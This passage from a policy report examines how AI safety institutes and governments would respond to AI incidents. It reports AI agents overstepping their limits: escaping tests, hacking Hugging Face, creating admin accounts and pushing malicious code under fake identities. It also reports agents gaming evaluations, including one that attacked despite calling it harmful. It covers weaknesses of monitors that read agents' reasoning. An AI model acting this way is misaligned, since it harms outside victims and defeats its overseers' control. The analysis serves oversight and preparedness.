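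The strongest case is for giving existing emergency services access to AI expertise, with one agency clearly in charge. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance. They found no British body responsible for working out, across all departments, what capabilities the government would need in an AI crisis.

### Would the money go to waste?

A response team can be a good investment even if it waits for years and never faces a crisis, just as a fire brigade can be in a year without fires. Suppose a team costs £10 million a year, the yearly chance of a crisis is 2%, and the team would reduce a £5 billion loss by a fifth. It would then save an expected £20 million a year, twice its cost. If the chance were 0.5%, it would save only £5 million, half its cost. Nobody knows the true chance, so this kind of calculation can't settle how much to spend.

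Governments can reduce the risk of waste by starting with preparations that are cheap or would be useful even without a crisis. Choosing a lead agency costs very little, and so does checking whether officials have working contacts at the AI companies, cloud providers and allied governments. An institute's evaluators are useful between crises because they test models. Testing also gives them practice in some of the skills a crisis response would need, such as reading an agent's logs and working out what it can do. A large reserve of staff and equipment kept only for crises would be much harder to justify.

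Better warning would also help governments time their spending. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that the EU's code of practice asks developers to estimate when they might build models that go beyond their current highest risk tier, so that authorities can plan ahead. If several companies expect to do so next spring, a government can hire specialists this winter. These estimates may be wrong, and companies have reasons to be vague, but they are more useful to a finance ministry than a general warning that AI is advancing.

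A plan is more likely to waste money if nobody keeps it up to date. The American planning scenarios from the mid-2000s kept shaping the national list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. The National (2024) reports that Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Covid inquiry, wants Britain to test its pandemic strategy in a nationwide exercise at least every three years. Three years is far too long for AI, since UK AISI has had to replace its cyber tests within months. A small exercise every few months, with new scenarios each time, would probably be more useful than a national event that takes a year to organise.

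### Could a government abuse emergency powers?

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare legal powers as well as expertise. These powers would let officials demand data quickly and temporarily restrict AI systems in a crisis. They would take effect automatically under conditions set in advance. Courts would enforce limits on them, and strict transparency rules would apply.

A government could misuse such powers. It might call a popular chatbot's criticism of the president a threat to national security, or shut down one company's model to help a rival with better political connections. The pilot's scenarios on concentration of power are a reminder that a government might itself be the source of an AI crisis, in which case a stronger emergency law could make things worse.

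Waiting for a crisis doesn't remove this danger, because frightened legislators may grant broader powers than they would have accepted a year earlier. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. A parliament that writes the law in calmer times can build in protections. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament doesn't approve them within seven days of receiving them. An emergency law on AI could copy both limits and require the government to publish its reasons.

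Automatic activation is the riskiest part of the Chatham House proposal. Early evidence about an AI incident is often unclear, and a false alarm could give the government new powers before anyone had checked what happened. A safer design would automatically bring the right people together within an hour of a threshold being crossed, then require a named minister to decide whether to use the powers and answer for that decision. Governments can do most of the preparation under existing laws, including training staff, agreeing who leads and rehearsing the first day of an incident.

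## What would an institute do once an incident begins?

Responding to an incident involves about six stages: detecting it, reporting it, working out how serious it is (triage), containing it, restoring normal operations and learning from it. The stages overlap, and responders may have to go back a stage when new facts come in. An institute can do little to contain an incident, because it usually runs neither the AI model nor the computers the model is using. It can help most with triage, when officials have to judge a system that hardly anyone outside its developer has examined.

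### The October 2026 guidance

In October 2026 CAISSI, the NSA and the cyber agency CISA published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Over the summer, agents from several leading developers had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the government's most detailed cybersecurity advice for these environments, though companies do not have to follow it.

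| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and secure the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents. |
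| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. |

Reporting is the last of the ten practices, but the agencies want companies to consult the whole list throughout an incident. The advice on preparation is the most concrete. Companies should give an agent access only to what its task requires, build ways to stop it quickly, and expect it to find and exploit security mistakes often.

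*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) says its advice particularly concerns unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. UK AISI and CAISSI test such models, so an institute should follow the practices too.

NIST's definition of a control incident includes cases where an agent breaks an implicit limit. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make a program run faster, and the agent switches off the program's security log because logging slows it down. Nobody had forbidden this, but any engineer would have assumed it was off limits. The action can count as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. If a colleague had stopped the agent just before it switched off the log, that would have been a near-miss.

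Under the US legal definition that NIST quotes, a cybersecurity incident is an event that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its information, or that breaks laws, security policies or acceptable-use rules. Switching off the log would probably count too.

The agencies don't describe control incidents consistently. The NSA's press release (2026) refers to significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". That wording would cover an agent that obeys a criminal's hidden commands, whose actions the guidance treats as instructed. It would also leave out an incident that had no effect outside the laboratory, which the guidance includes. A company relying on the press release might therefore report the wrong events.

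The guidance also covers only some of the incidents that a government might need an institute's help with. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a May presentation for NIST and CAISSI (then CAISI), proposed two broad categories: attacks on AI systems, and harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI. If a chatbot helps someone make a biological weapon, that falls into the second category, but it isn't a control incident if the chatbot is doing what the user asked.

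### Detecting and reporting an incident

The developer has the best chance of noticing a control incident early, because it can see what its agents do on its own systems. But the agents do far more than people can review. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models during tests. The agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone, and a monitor built from a similar model may well have the same blind spots.

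An institute can test a company's monitors before an incident, though it doesn't watch the company's systems from day to day. It could stage 50 harmless imitations of forbidden behaviour and count the alarms. If the monitor catches 45, it misses one in ten. An agent that needed one forbidden step to do damage would then go unnoticed 10% of the time, and one that needed three would go unnoticed 0.1% of the time if the misses were independent. Few outsiders do such testing. Somani and colleagues found that detection depended mainly on developers' own evaluations and monitoring, with little validation by independent evaluators.

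The first alarm may also come from a victim or a cloud provider. The October guidance asks companies to set up channels for such reports, but a hospital that finds an intruder on its network won't know which company's agent it is, or even that it is an AI agent. It will call the cyber agency, so the agency's staff have to recognise when to bring in the institute.

AI developers have some legal duties to report incidents, but these are incomplete, as are the rules for victims. A planned American rule would require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule was still awaiting White House review in November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA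 Mandate Waits* (2026). Meanwhile, CISA has added more detail about attackers' methods to its reporting form.

An institute should see reports from both victims and AI developers. Suppose a hospital tells CISA about an unusually persistent intruder on the same day that a developer tells another office it has lost track of an agent. Each report looks manageable by itself. Someone who reads both and knows how that agent behaves might realise within an hour that they describe the same event.

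### Working out how serious it is

Officials first need to know whether an AI system caused the event, which system it was, and what it could do next. An institute that has tested the system may already have part of the answer. If the system were GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, UK AISI could brief ministers on its Zero Energy results on the first night, including what the test hadn't measured. A team that had never tested the model would need days to learn as much.

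The developer still has to supply the evidence, such as the agent's instructions, its logs and the version of the model that was running. An institute that receives only the developer's summary can check whether the account is plausible but not whether it is complete. Intelligence agencies and police have to find out whether a person was directing the agent, since they can trace payments and communications.

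Some events are serious enough to escalate before anyone has confirmed harm. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes three immediate triggers: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the escape or theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. A national emergency centre could use the same triggers to decide when to wake the institute's staff, since a false alarm would do little harm compared with missing the hours when containment was still easy.

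For everything else, responders need a common severity scale. Under the October guidance, each company sets its own criteria and scores, and a shared incident severity score is left to future work. Until the agencies produce one, a "level 3" at one company might be a "level 1" at another. If two incidents happened at once, CISA couldn't use the companies' scores to decide which needed its staff first.

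The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a five-level scale of warning signs. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several uses. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, strategic concealment by a model and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

This scale would help track how a danger develops over months. It is less suitable for the first hours of an emergency, because a single escaped agent might look like an isolated incident until it had done damage. An emergency score should also reflect how fast the event could spread and how long officials have before containment becomes much harder.

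Ministers or the president's advisers have to decide how much disruption to accept. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a rehearsal of this kind of decision, in which participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response. An institute could tell such officials which claims about the agents were based on tests and which were guesses, but it couldn't make the recommendation for them.

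### Containing it

Containment depends on who controls the computers the agent is running on. If they are the developer's, the developer can shut the agent down in minutes. If they are rented, the cloud provider can suspend the account. If the agent has entered a hospital's network, the hospital and the cyber agency have to find and remove it without cutting off patient records or equipment. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA issued new defensive guidance in early December, as AI-driven attacks on government agencies and infrastructure became more common.

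An institute can advise on which measures are likely to work. Suppose a developer proposes to leave an agent online with a new filter meant to block its access to payment systems. The institute could test the filter on a copy of the agent in a sealed environment and find out in an hour that the agent can still make payments through another tool. That would be a strong argument for a full shutdown.

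Responders also need to save evidence, and switching off a machine can destroy some of it. The guidance lists collecting evidence just before shutdown, but that order can't always be right. If an agent is disabling a water company's controls, the operator should stop it at once and accept some gaps in the record. Taking an extra half-hour to copy the logs adds little risk when the agent is idle on an isolated machine, and the logs may show where else to look.

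Preparation helps only if someone detects the problem early enough. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices.

### Recovering and learning from it

Once the immediate danger is over, the developer will want to restart its work. Johnson reports that the guidance asks company executives to take more personal responsibility for pausing and restarting projects after their staff explain the risks. This is sensible because the engineers who fixed a fault may be under pressure to say that it won't happen again.

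An institute can test the fix independently, but ruling out a rare fault takes many runs. If the agent broke its limits in one run out of 500, the institute would need roughly 1,500 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Those runs would also have to recreate the conditions in which the agent failed. If the institute can't do this, the executives should know that the fix is largely untested, and they could restart the agent with less access.

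An institute without a regulator's powers can't stop a developer from restarting its agent too early. A cyber agency can tell victims when it thinks their systems are safe to reconnect, but that doesn't establish whether the developer's agent is safe to use.

Institutes are well placed to turn one company's incident into a test and run it on other companies' models, ideally before the same fault causes a second incident. The first company is unlikely to do this because it rarely has privileged access to its competitors' unreleased models.

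An institute can also publish guidance on what responders elsewhere should consider. Japan AISI has published a framework for responding to AI incidents, aimed at security teams, senior managers and policymakers. The framework describes a general approach and leaves detailed procedures to each organisation, so a hospital, for example, would still have to decide who may switch off its diagnostic system overnight.

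### Which earlier proposals have governments adopted?

Many of these ideas are older than the incidents of 2026. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) argued that the US government should prepare for AI emergencies much as it does for terrorism and pandemics, without knowing exactly what form they will take or when they will come. They examined three scenarios: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model's weights, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

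In the first scenario, a company uses a new model to automate much of its own research, speeding it up about tenfold. Evaluations suggest the model will soon be able to reliably deceive the scientists overseeing it. Some employees are worried but don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

Several of the paper's ten recommendations would help those employees. Officials would regularly interview staff at AI companies, place auditors inside the companies, and run a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency. Wasil and colleagues also recommended written plans that specify when to use them, regular drills, and an emergency unit that would forecast dangerous abilities and alert national security advisers.

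A year later, Somani and colleagues at the research organisation RAND focused on loss of control. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They asked governments to agree on a definition, consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers. They also asked developers to rehearse their escalation procedures and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

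Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) pointed out that "loss of control" already appeared in California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, although policymakers had no shared understanding of the term that they could act on. The responsibilities of developers, deployers and users are also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, still lists clarifying them as future work.

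| Proposal | Made by | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A shared definition | Somani and colleagues | Partly adopted: US agencies define a control incident, but the term also covers much milder events than loss of control |
| Mandatory reporting | Somani and colleagues | Adopted in the EU and California; New York follows in January 2027 |
| Whistleblower protection | Somani and colleagues | Adopted in California for some employees of AI developers |
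| Auditors inside companies | Wasil and colleagues | Partly adopted: six companies have agreed to hire private auditors, who would not work for the government |
| Drills | Both | Voluntary for companies under the October guidance |
| Plans with triggers | Wasil and colleagues | China's national emergency plan covers AI; a common US severity score is still to come |
| Clear responsibilities | Wasil and colleagues | Unsettled |

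Governments have done more to place duties on companies than to prepare themselves. China is a partial exception. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang and Kodama, 2025) finds that AI companies' safety policies fit into the prevention and monitoring phases of China's four-phase emergency system, and recommends that Chinese regulators make such policies compulsory. But a company's safety policy can't replace public plans for response and recovery, which need officials who can act outside the company.

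### An unreleased model on rented computers

Suppose that at 11 p.m. on a Friday, an engineer at an American cloud company notices that a new customer has given false contact details and is running something very large on 40 rented machines. Some of the files are labelled with the name of a well-known American AI developer. The engineer calls the developer, which confirms by midnight that the files are an unauthorised copy of a model it hasn't released.

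The cloud provider noticed first, because it could see its own machines and the customer's account. The developer might have noticed earlier if it had been watching for unauthorised copies of its weights, as the October guidance recommends. CAISSI could not have noticed, even if it had tested the model the week before.

It is less obvious who should lead. In an ordinary cyber incident, the FBI investigates and CISA helps those affected. That arrangement works if a thief copied the model. If the model's own uninstructed actions led to the copy, this is a control incident, and there may be no criminal to find. On the first night, nobody knows which it is. The sensible choice is for CISA to coordinate from the start, with the FBI investigating and CAISI advising both. The agencies can change the lead later, but starting without one could delay the response by hours.

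CAISSI's first job is to say what the model could do. If it has tested the model, it can send CISA the results immediately. If it hasn't, it needs the developer to provide a matching copy in a sealed environment, where evaluators can check the most urgent abilities, such as hacking and resisting shutdown. They can also give the copy the original model's last known instructions to see whether it repeats the behaviour. A repeat would support the theory that the model acted by itself, but the absence of one wouldn't prove that a thief was responsible.

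No one should wait for those tests before isolating the 40 machines, because nobody else uses them and disconnecting them would harm no innocent customer. If the model were also running a hospital's appointment system, the tests would matter much more to the decision, and the provider would also need to know what would stop working and whether the hospital had a backup.

The quickest way to end the incident is probably for the cloud provider to suspend the account under its contract. Providers normally reserve the right to suspend accounts that use false details or threaten security, so an employee can act without a court order. The provider should save a copy of the evidence, disconnect the machines, and check for related accounts. The developer should check whether other copies of the model have left its systems.

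If the provider refused to act, the government would have to rely on laws written for other purposes. The FBI could ask a judge for a warrant to seize the machines as evidence of a crime, but it would have to show probable cause, which is harder if no human seems to have committed one. A 2016 federal trade-secrets law also lets owners ask for an emergency seizure of stolen secrets, though Congress wrote it with human thieves in mind. CAISI cannot order a shutdown, but its evidence could help persuade a judge that the danger was urgent.

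In Britain, the provider could also suspend the account under its contract, and the NCSC would be the natural coordinator. If the provider refused, police could seek a warrant. Emergency regulations would be a last resort. In either country, officials could remove much of the uncertainty by asking the main cloud providers now whether they would act on a developer's request, and whom they would call outside working hours.

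### Should an institute have a formal role?

A government could leave its institute out of the response, so that evaluators would keep testing new models and the institute wouldn't need a night shift. The cyber agency could get advice from the developer or private specialists instead. But the developer may have caused the incident, and the specialists may depend on the developer for work. Johnson reports that critics already think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a small group of research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, to test their models and respond to incidents.

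Wilkinson and colleagues instead want governments to give institutes a formal crisis mandate, with money to support it, and to place institute staff close to political leaders. Institutes already have testing experience and agreements with developers that other public bodies lack. A mandate would also guarantee that somebody calls them when an incident begins. An institute that is only an optional adviser may not hear about an incident until the second day, after the developer has restarted the system and overwritten the logs.

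*Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, an Open Forum article by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors, responds to Australia's decision to handle AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. The framework assigns leaders and plans to particular hazards. Its closest match for an AI incident is a cyber incident, which Australia defines as an event affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data.

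Grundy and Sadler argue that this definition misses some of the worst AI incidents. If a chatbot coaches someone through making a biological weapon, nobody has broken into a computer, yet under cyber arrangements the cybersecurity minister would lead the response and the Department of Home Affairs would coordinate it. The responders might know how to repair a network but not how to judge the chatbot's advice or contain a pathogen. The plan might also omit useful measures, such as restricting access to a model or asking a data centre to stop running it.

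Their second example, a model that evades its operator and copies itself, is weaker. They say the harm comes from the model's behaviour, not from a compromised system. But if the model copies itself onto other people's computers without permission, those systems are compromised, and a cyber agency is the right body to secure them. The mismatch is clearest when the model uses properly rented machines. Even then, the American definition of a cyber incident might apply, because it includes breaches of acceptable-use rules.

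Grundy and Sadler want Australia to name AI incidents in its existing framework and write a plan for including AI companies, data-centre operators and safety experts in its National Coordination Mechanism, which brings together the organisations needed in a crisis. They also want the government to check whether its critical-infrastructure law covers the companies that run frontier models and supply their computing power. They don't ask for a new agency, and Australia could do all of this without putting its AI Safety Institute in command.

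Putting an institute in command would leave politicians dealing with competing authorities, as Wilkinson and colleagues themselves warn. A cyber agency already has the necessary contacts at hospitals and power companies. Developers might also become as guarded in routine testing as they are with a regulator. And if the incident began inside the institute, as one did at UK AISI in July, it would lead the investigation of its own mistake.

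The best arrangement is for the institute to advise an existing emergency centre and have a guaranteed place in the response. The centre would have to call the institute within an hour of any suspected AI incident, and the developer would have to give the institute the relevant logs. The institute would put its assessment in writing, including what it didn't know, so that ministers couldn't later claim that its warning had been clearer or more reassuring than it was. If the incident began inside the institute, outside evaluators would take its place.

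The American government has taken some steps towards this. Its 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted by Raunak and Cihon, calls for adding AI to existing incident-response procedures and puts NIST, CAISI's parent agency, in charge of working with industry on standards and technical tools for response teams. But that doesn't guarantee that anyone will call CAISI's evaluators during an incident.

An institute could provide this guarantee with only 12 experts on a rota. Two would be on call each week, so each person would serve one week in six, and they could do their normal work unless they were called. UK AISI could manage this easily. CAISSI is much smaller, so it would have to either put a large share of its experts on the rota or borrow some from other agencies.

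## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, agents from several developers acted against real people and organisations during tests. As far as is publicly known, none of these control incidents forced a government to make emergency decisions, so none became an AI crisis. They are still the closest the institutes have come to being tested under pressure. UK AISI was in the most awkward position because it had to respond to its own failure.

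### UK AISI's own incident

In late July, UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with the developers' cyber filters off. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. The dates below come mostly from UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Agents begin taking unsanctioned action on the live internet |
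| 28 July, morning | Security staff receive an alert about unusual data leaving a test system, and evaluators start reviewing the agent's activity within minutes |
| 28 July, within an hour of the alert | The institute stops all the runs and isolates the machines |
| 4 August | It publishes an account of the incident |
| August and September | It pauses its riskiest cyber tests and strengthens its security with the NCSC's support |
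| 1 October | It announces that it can resume most testing |
| 23 October | UK AISI and Anthropic publish separate analyses of the agents' behaviour |

Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it.

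The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who was also suspicious of the code opened it only in a sealed environment. UK AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on human vigilance. Before publishing, it worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

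The agents were contained within an hour of the alert, but they had been active since 25 July, so UK AISI may have taken three days to notice them. It noticed then because an agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, set off a general security alarm. UK AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself. An agent doing the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued for much longer.

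Some of the causes were simple mistakes. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. Evaluators had also assumed that a model with safety training wouldn't need to be told to leave outsiders alone, so they didn't include that instruction. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

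UK AISI also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and hadn't reconsidered soon enough. It had reason to reconsider on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company and UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its own cyber evaluations. Four days later, UK AISI was still running agents with open internet access and no live monitoring.

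The institute now requires evaluators to justify internet access. It has also redesigned its evaluations and added monitoring while they run, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It searched its archives for similar behaviour it might have missed. By early August it had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

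The changes soon proved useful. A misconfiguration in November's test of GPT-6.2 Astra made a result less clear, but it endangered nobody outside the test because the range had no internet connection.

But the pause also meant that UK AISI didn't run its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. In February, it had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which implies growth of about a third in two months. A government that relies on one team for these tests will know less about new models while that team's testing is paused after an accident.

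### Did the model think its targets were real?

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", which suggested the innocent explanation that it took them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026).

During a long task, software regularly summarizes an agent's work so far, and the agent continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the test. They let the model continue in a simulation without internet access, 25 times for each number of additions. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would hurt anyone.

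After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it went on attacking, or preparing to attack, in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but even 3% is far too high for a model that has been told not to attack.

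So a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model probably used "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it continue the task. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they couldn't test this without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

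Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. For three of them, the gap between what they said and what they did almost disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, so that part of the finding is less certain.

UK AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios based on its own accident and tested eight other models on them. Six sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. A company would have struggled to run this test, because few can test competitors' models with the safeguards off and read the models' full reasoning.

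Anthropic examined the same incident in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026), judged its model's behaviour severe. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement about whether Anthropic's newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were better at recognising a test.

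UK AISI doesn't think its evidence can settle this. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but the newer Claude models suspected that their alignment was being tested far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. A bank deciding whether to let Opus 5.5 work unsupervised for a week should therefore treat that result with some caution.

The findings also show a weakness in monitoring agents by reading their reasoning. In another of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed the problem because the model's reasoning had justified its actions as legitimate. A monitor that checks what the agent does, such as whether it contacts an address outside the exercise, doesn't depend on those justifications.

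### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident was much larger. In July its agents got out of a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, to find material that would help them with their test. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did.

OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents earlier. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes what its staff knew:

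- On 26 May or thereabouts, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to similar activity in a cyber evaluation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software server. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found.
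- On 7 July OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. The leaders in charge of incident response hadn't yet grasped what the messages between agents meant.

Agents escaped through a different flaw the next day, and from 11 to 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July, when it still did not know who was responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face warned that AI agents greatly increase the volume of evidence defenders must interpret.

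On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company realised that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack.

Two days later, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about unusual activity on its own systems. On 20 July, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

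Reuters later reported that OpenAI didn't notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had been alerted, according to a summary by Paganini (2026) on the website Security Affairs. OpenAI replied that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them (Smith, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*). OpenAI's own timeline, published in August, supports the report's main claim.

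Containing the agents inside OpenAI also took time. On 20 July responders stopped the evaluation and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. OpenAI had reported all the main workloads shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and stopped another version from the same model family.

OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help with the response and asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. On 26 August, METR and Redwood reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently in most cases to learn how the test was scored. Their investigation covered the agents' behaviour, so it could not determine whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped the test in June.

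In its account of its initial response, OpenAI names no AI safety institute among the outside helpers. CAISSI (then CAISI) already had a testing agreement with the company and could have helped even without special powers. If OpenAI had told it about the compromised server on 5 July, and the FBI had passed on Hugging Face's report on the 16th, an evaluator who saw both might have asked OpenAI that day whether its agents were responsible.

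That would have come too late to help Hugging Face, but it might have stopped agents from seizing control of more of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The best opportunity came before OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. If it had asked outside evaluators to check its fixes then, they might at least have questioned why the agents were sending each other messages.

### Anthropic's incidents

According to Forkast, Anthropic paused all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its staff searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of earlier tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The company disclosed the cases on 30 July.

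The tests came from an outside evaluator, Irregular. Their instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In one case, 15 real systems downloaded a malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published.

In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found more tests with internet access, including one with a fourth break-in that the earlier search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. An automated first pass covered about 481 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million it had flagged. The search found the same four incidents and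 no others as severe.

Gathering evidence for the outside review had therefore exposed a mistake at Anthropic before the review had properly begun. Anthropic said its initial agreement with METR ran for eight weeks and let employees share confidential information with METR.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September its researchers had found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating real targets as simulated, and UK AISI later found much the same. The misconfigured tests made the incidents possible, but they don't explain that bias. An institute that had accepted Anthropic's first explanation might have advised other evaluators only to fix their network settings.

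Then, in late September, Anthropic discovered that its models had misused government and other systems. These incidents led to the White House's reporting demand in October. They may have fallen outside the earlier search, or they may have been less severe by the company's standards. In either case, the September all-clear had not ruled out further incidents.

Järviniemi and colleagues also point to incidents involving models from Meta and Google, so the problem isn't limited to two companies. METR is often the outside investigator. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all turned to it within a few weeks of each other. If several serious incidents happened at once, a single nonprofit would probably have to delay some investigations. Institutes could share the work on incidents they weren't involved in.

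### How quickly did they respond?

The table compares the incidents. Times in the last four columns run from detection unless a cell gives a date.

| Incident | Start to detection | Containment | Victims told | Government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Up to 3 days | Within 1 hour | Within 7 days | Unclear | 7 days |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 days | First measures in 1 day, last model version after 10 | 1 day, but Hugging Face already knew of the attack | Unclear; Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July | 2 days |
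| Anthropic, three incidents | Unclear | Unclear; all cyber tests stopped on 23 July | By 9 September | Unclear | 30 July |
| Anthropic, January incident | About 7 months | Unclear | By 9 September | Unclear | 9 September, after discovery in August |
| Anthropic, government systems | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | About 2 weeks |

OpenAI's 11-day delay runs from 8 July, when the agents escaped, to the alert on 19 July. The delay would be about eight weeks if counted from May, when a team first saw agents breaking the rules.

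In the incidents where the times are known, noticing the problem took longer than starting to contain it. A faster emergency team would have helped OpenAI only a little on 20 July, but a better decision on 27 June might have prevented the break-in.

UK AISI's containment time isn't a fair measure of how it would handle a crisis, because it ran the agents on its own machines, in one evaluation, and could stop everything at once. OpenAI had to track down agents in a large research system that its staff were still using. An institute called in to help with someone else's incident would face a problem closer to OpenAI's, but wouldn't know the system as well as OpenAI knew its own.

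The largest gap in the table is in the government column. UK AISI is part of a government department, but its account of the incident doesn't include when ministers were told, though they may have known within the hour. An institute's role in a crisis would largely be to inform decision-makers, so the time it takes to reach them is the figure it most needs to measure and publish.

### Do the institutes add to the danger?

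An institute runs some of the world's most capable models with their safeguards off. In July, this led a public body to expose members of the public to attacks by the agents it was testing. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, anyone who installed the software could have been a victim. The Record reported that the incident, together with the companies' disclosures, raised questions about liability and containment across the industry. Giving such models to more institutes creates more places where something could go wrong.

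The Democratic US congressman Ted Lieu argued that UK AISI's disclosure made it more urgent to pass his bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act before the end of the year.

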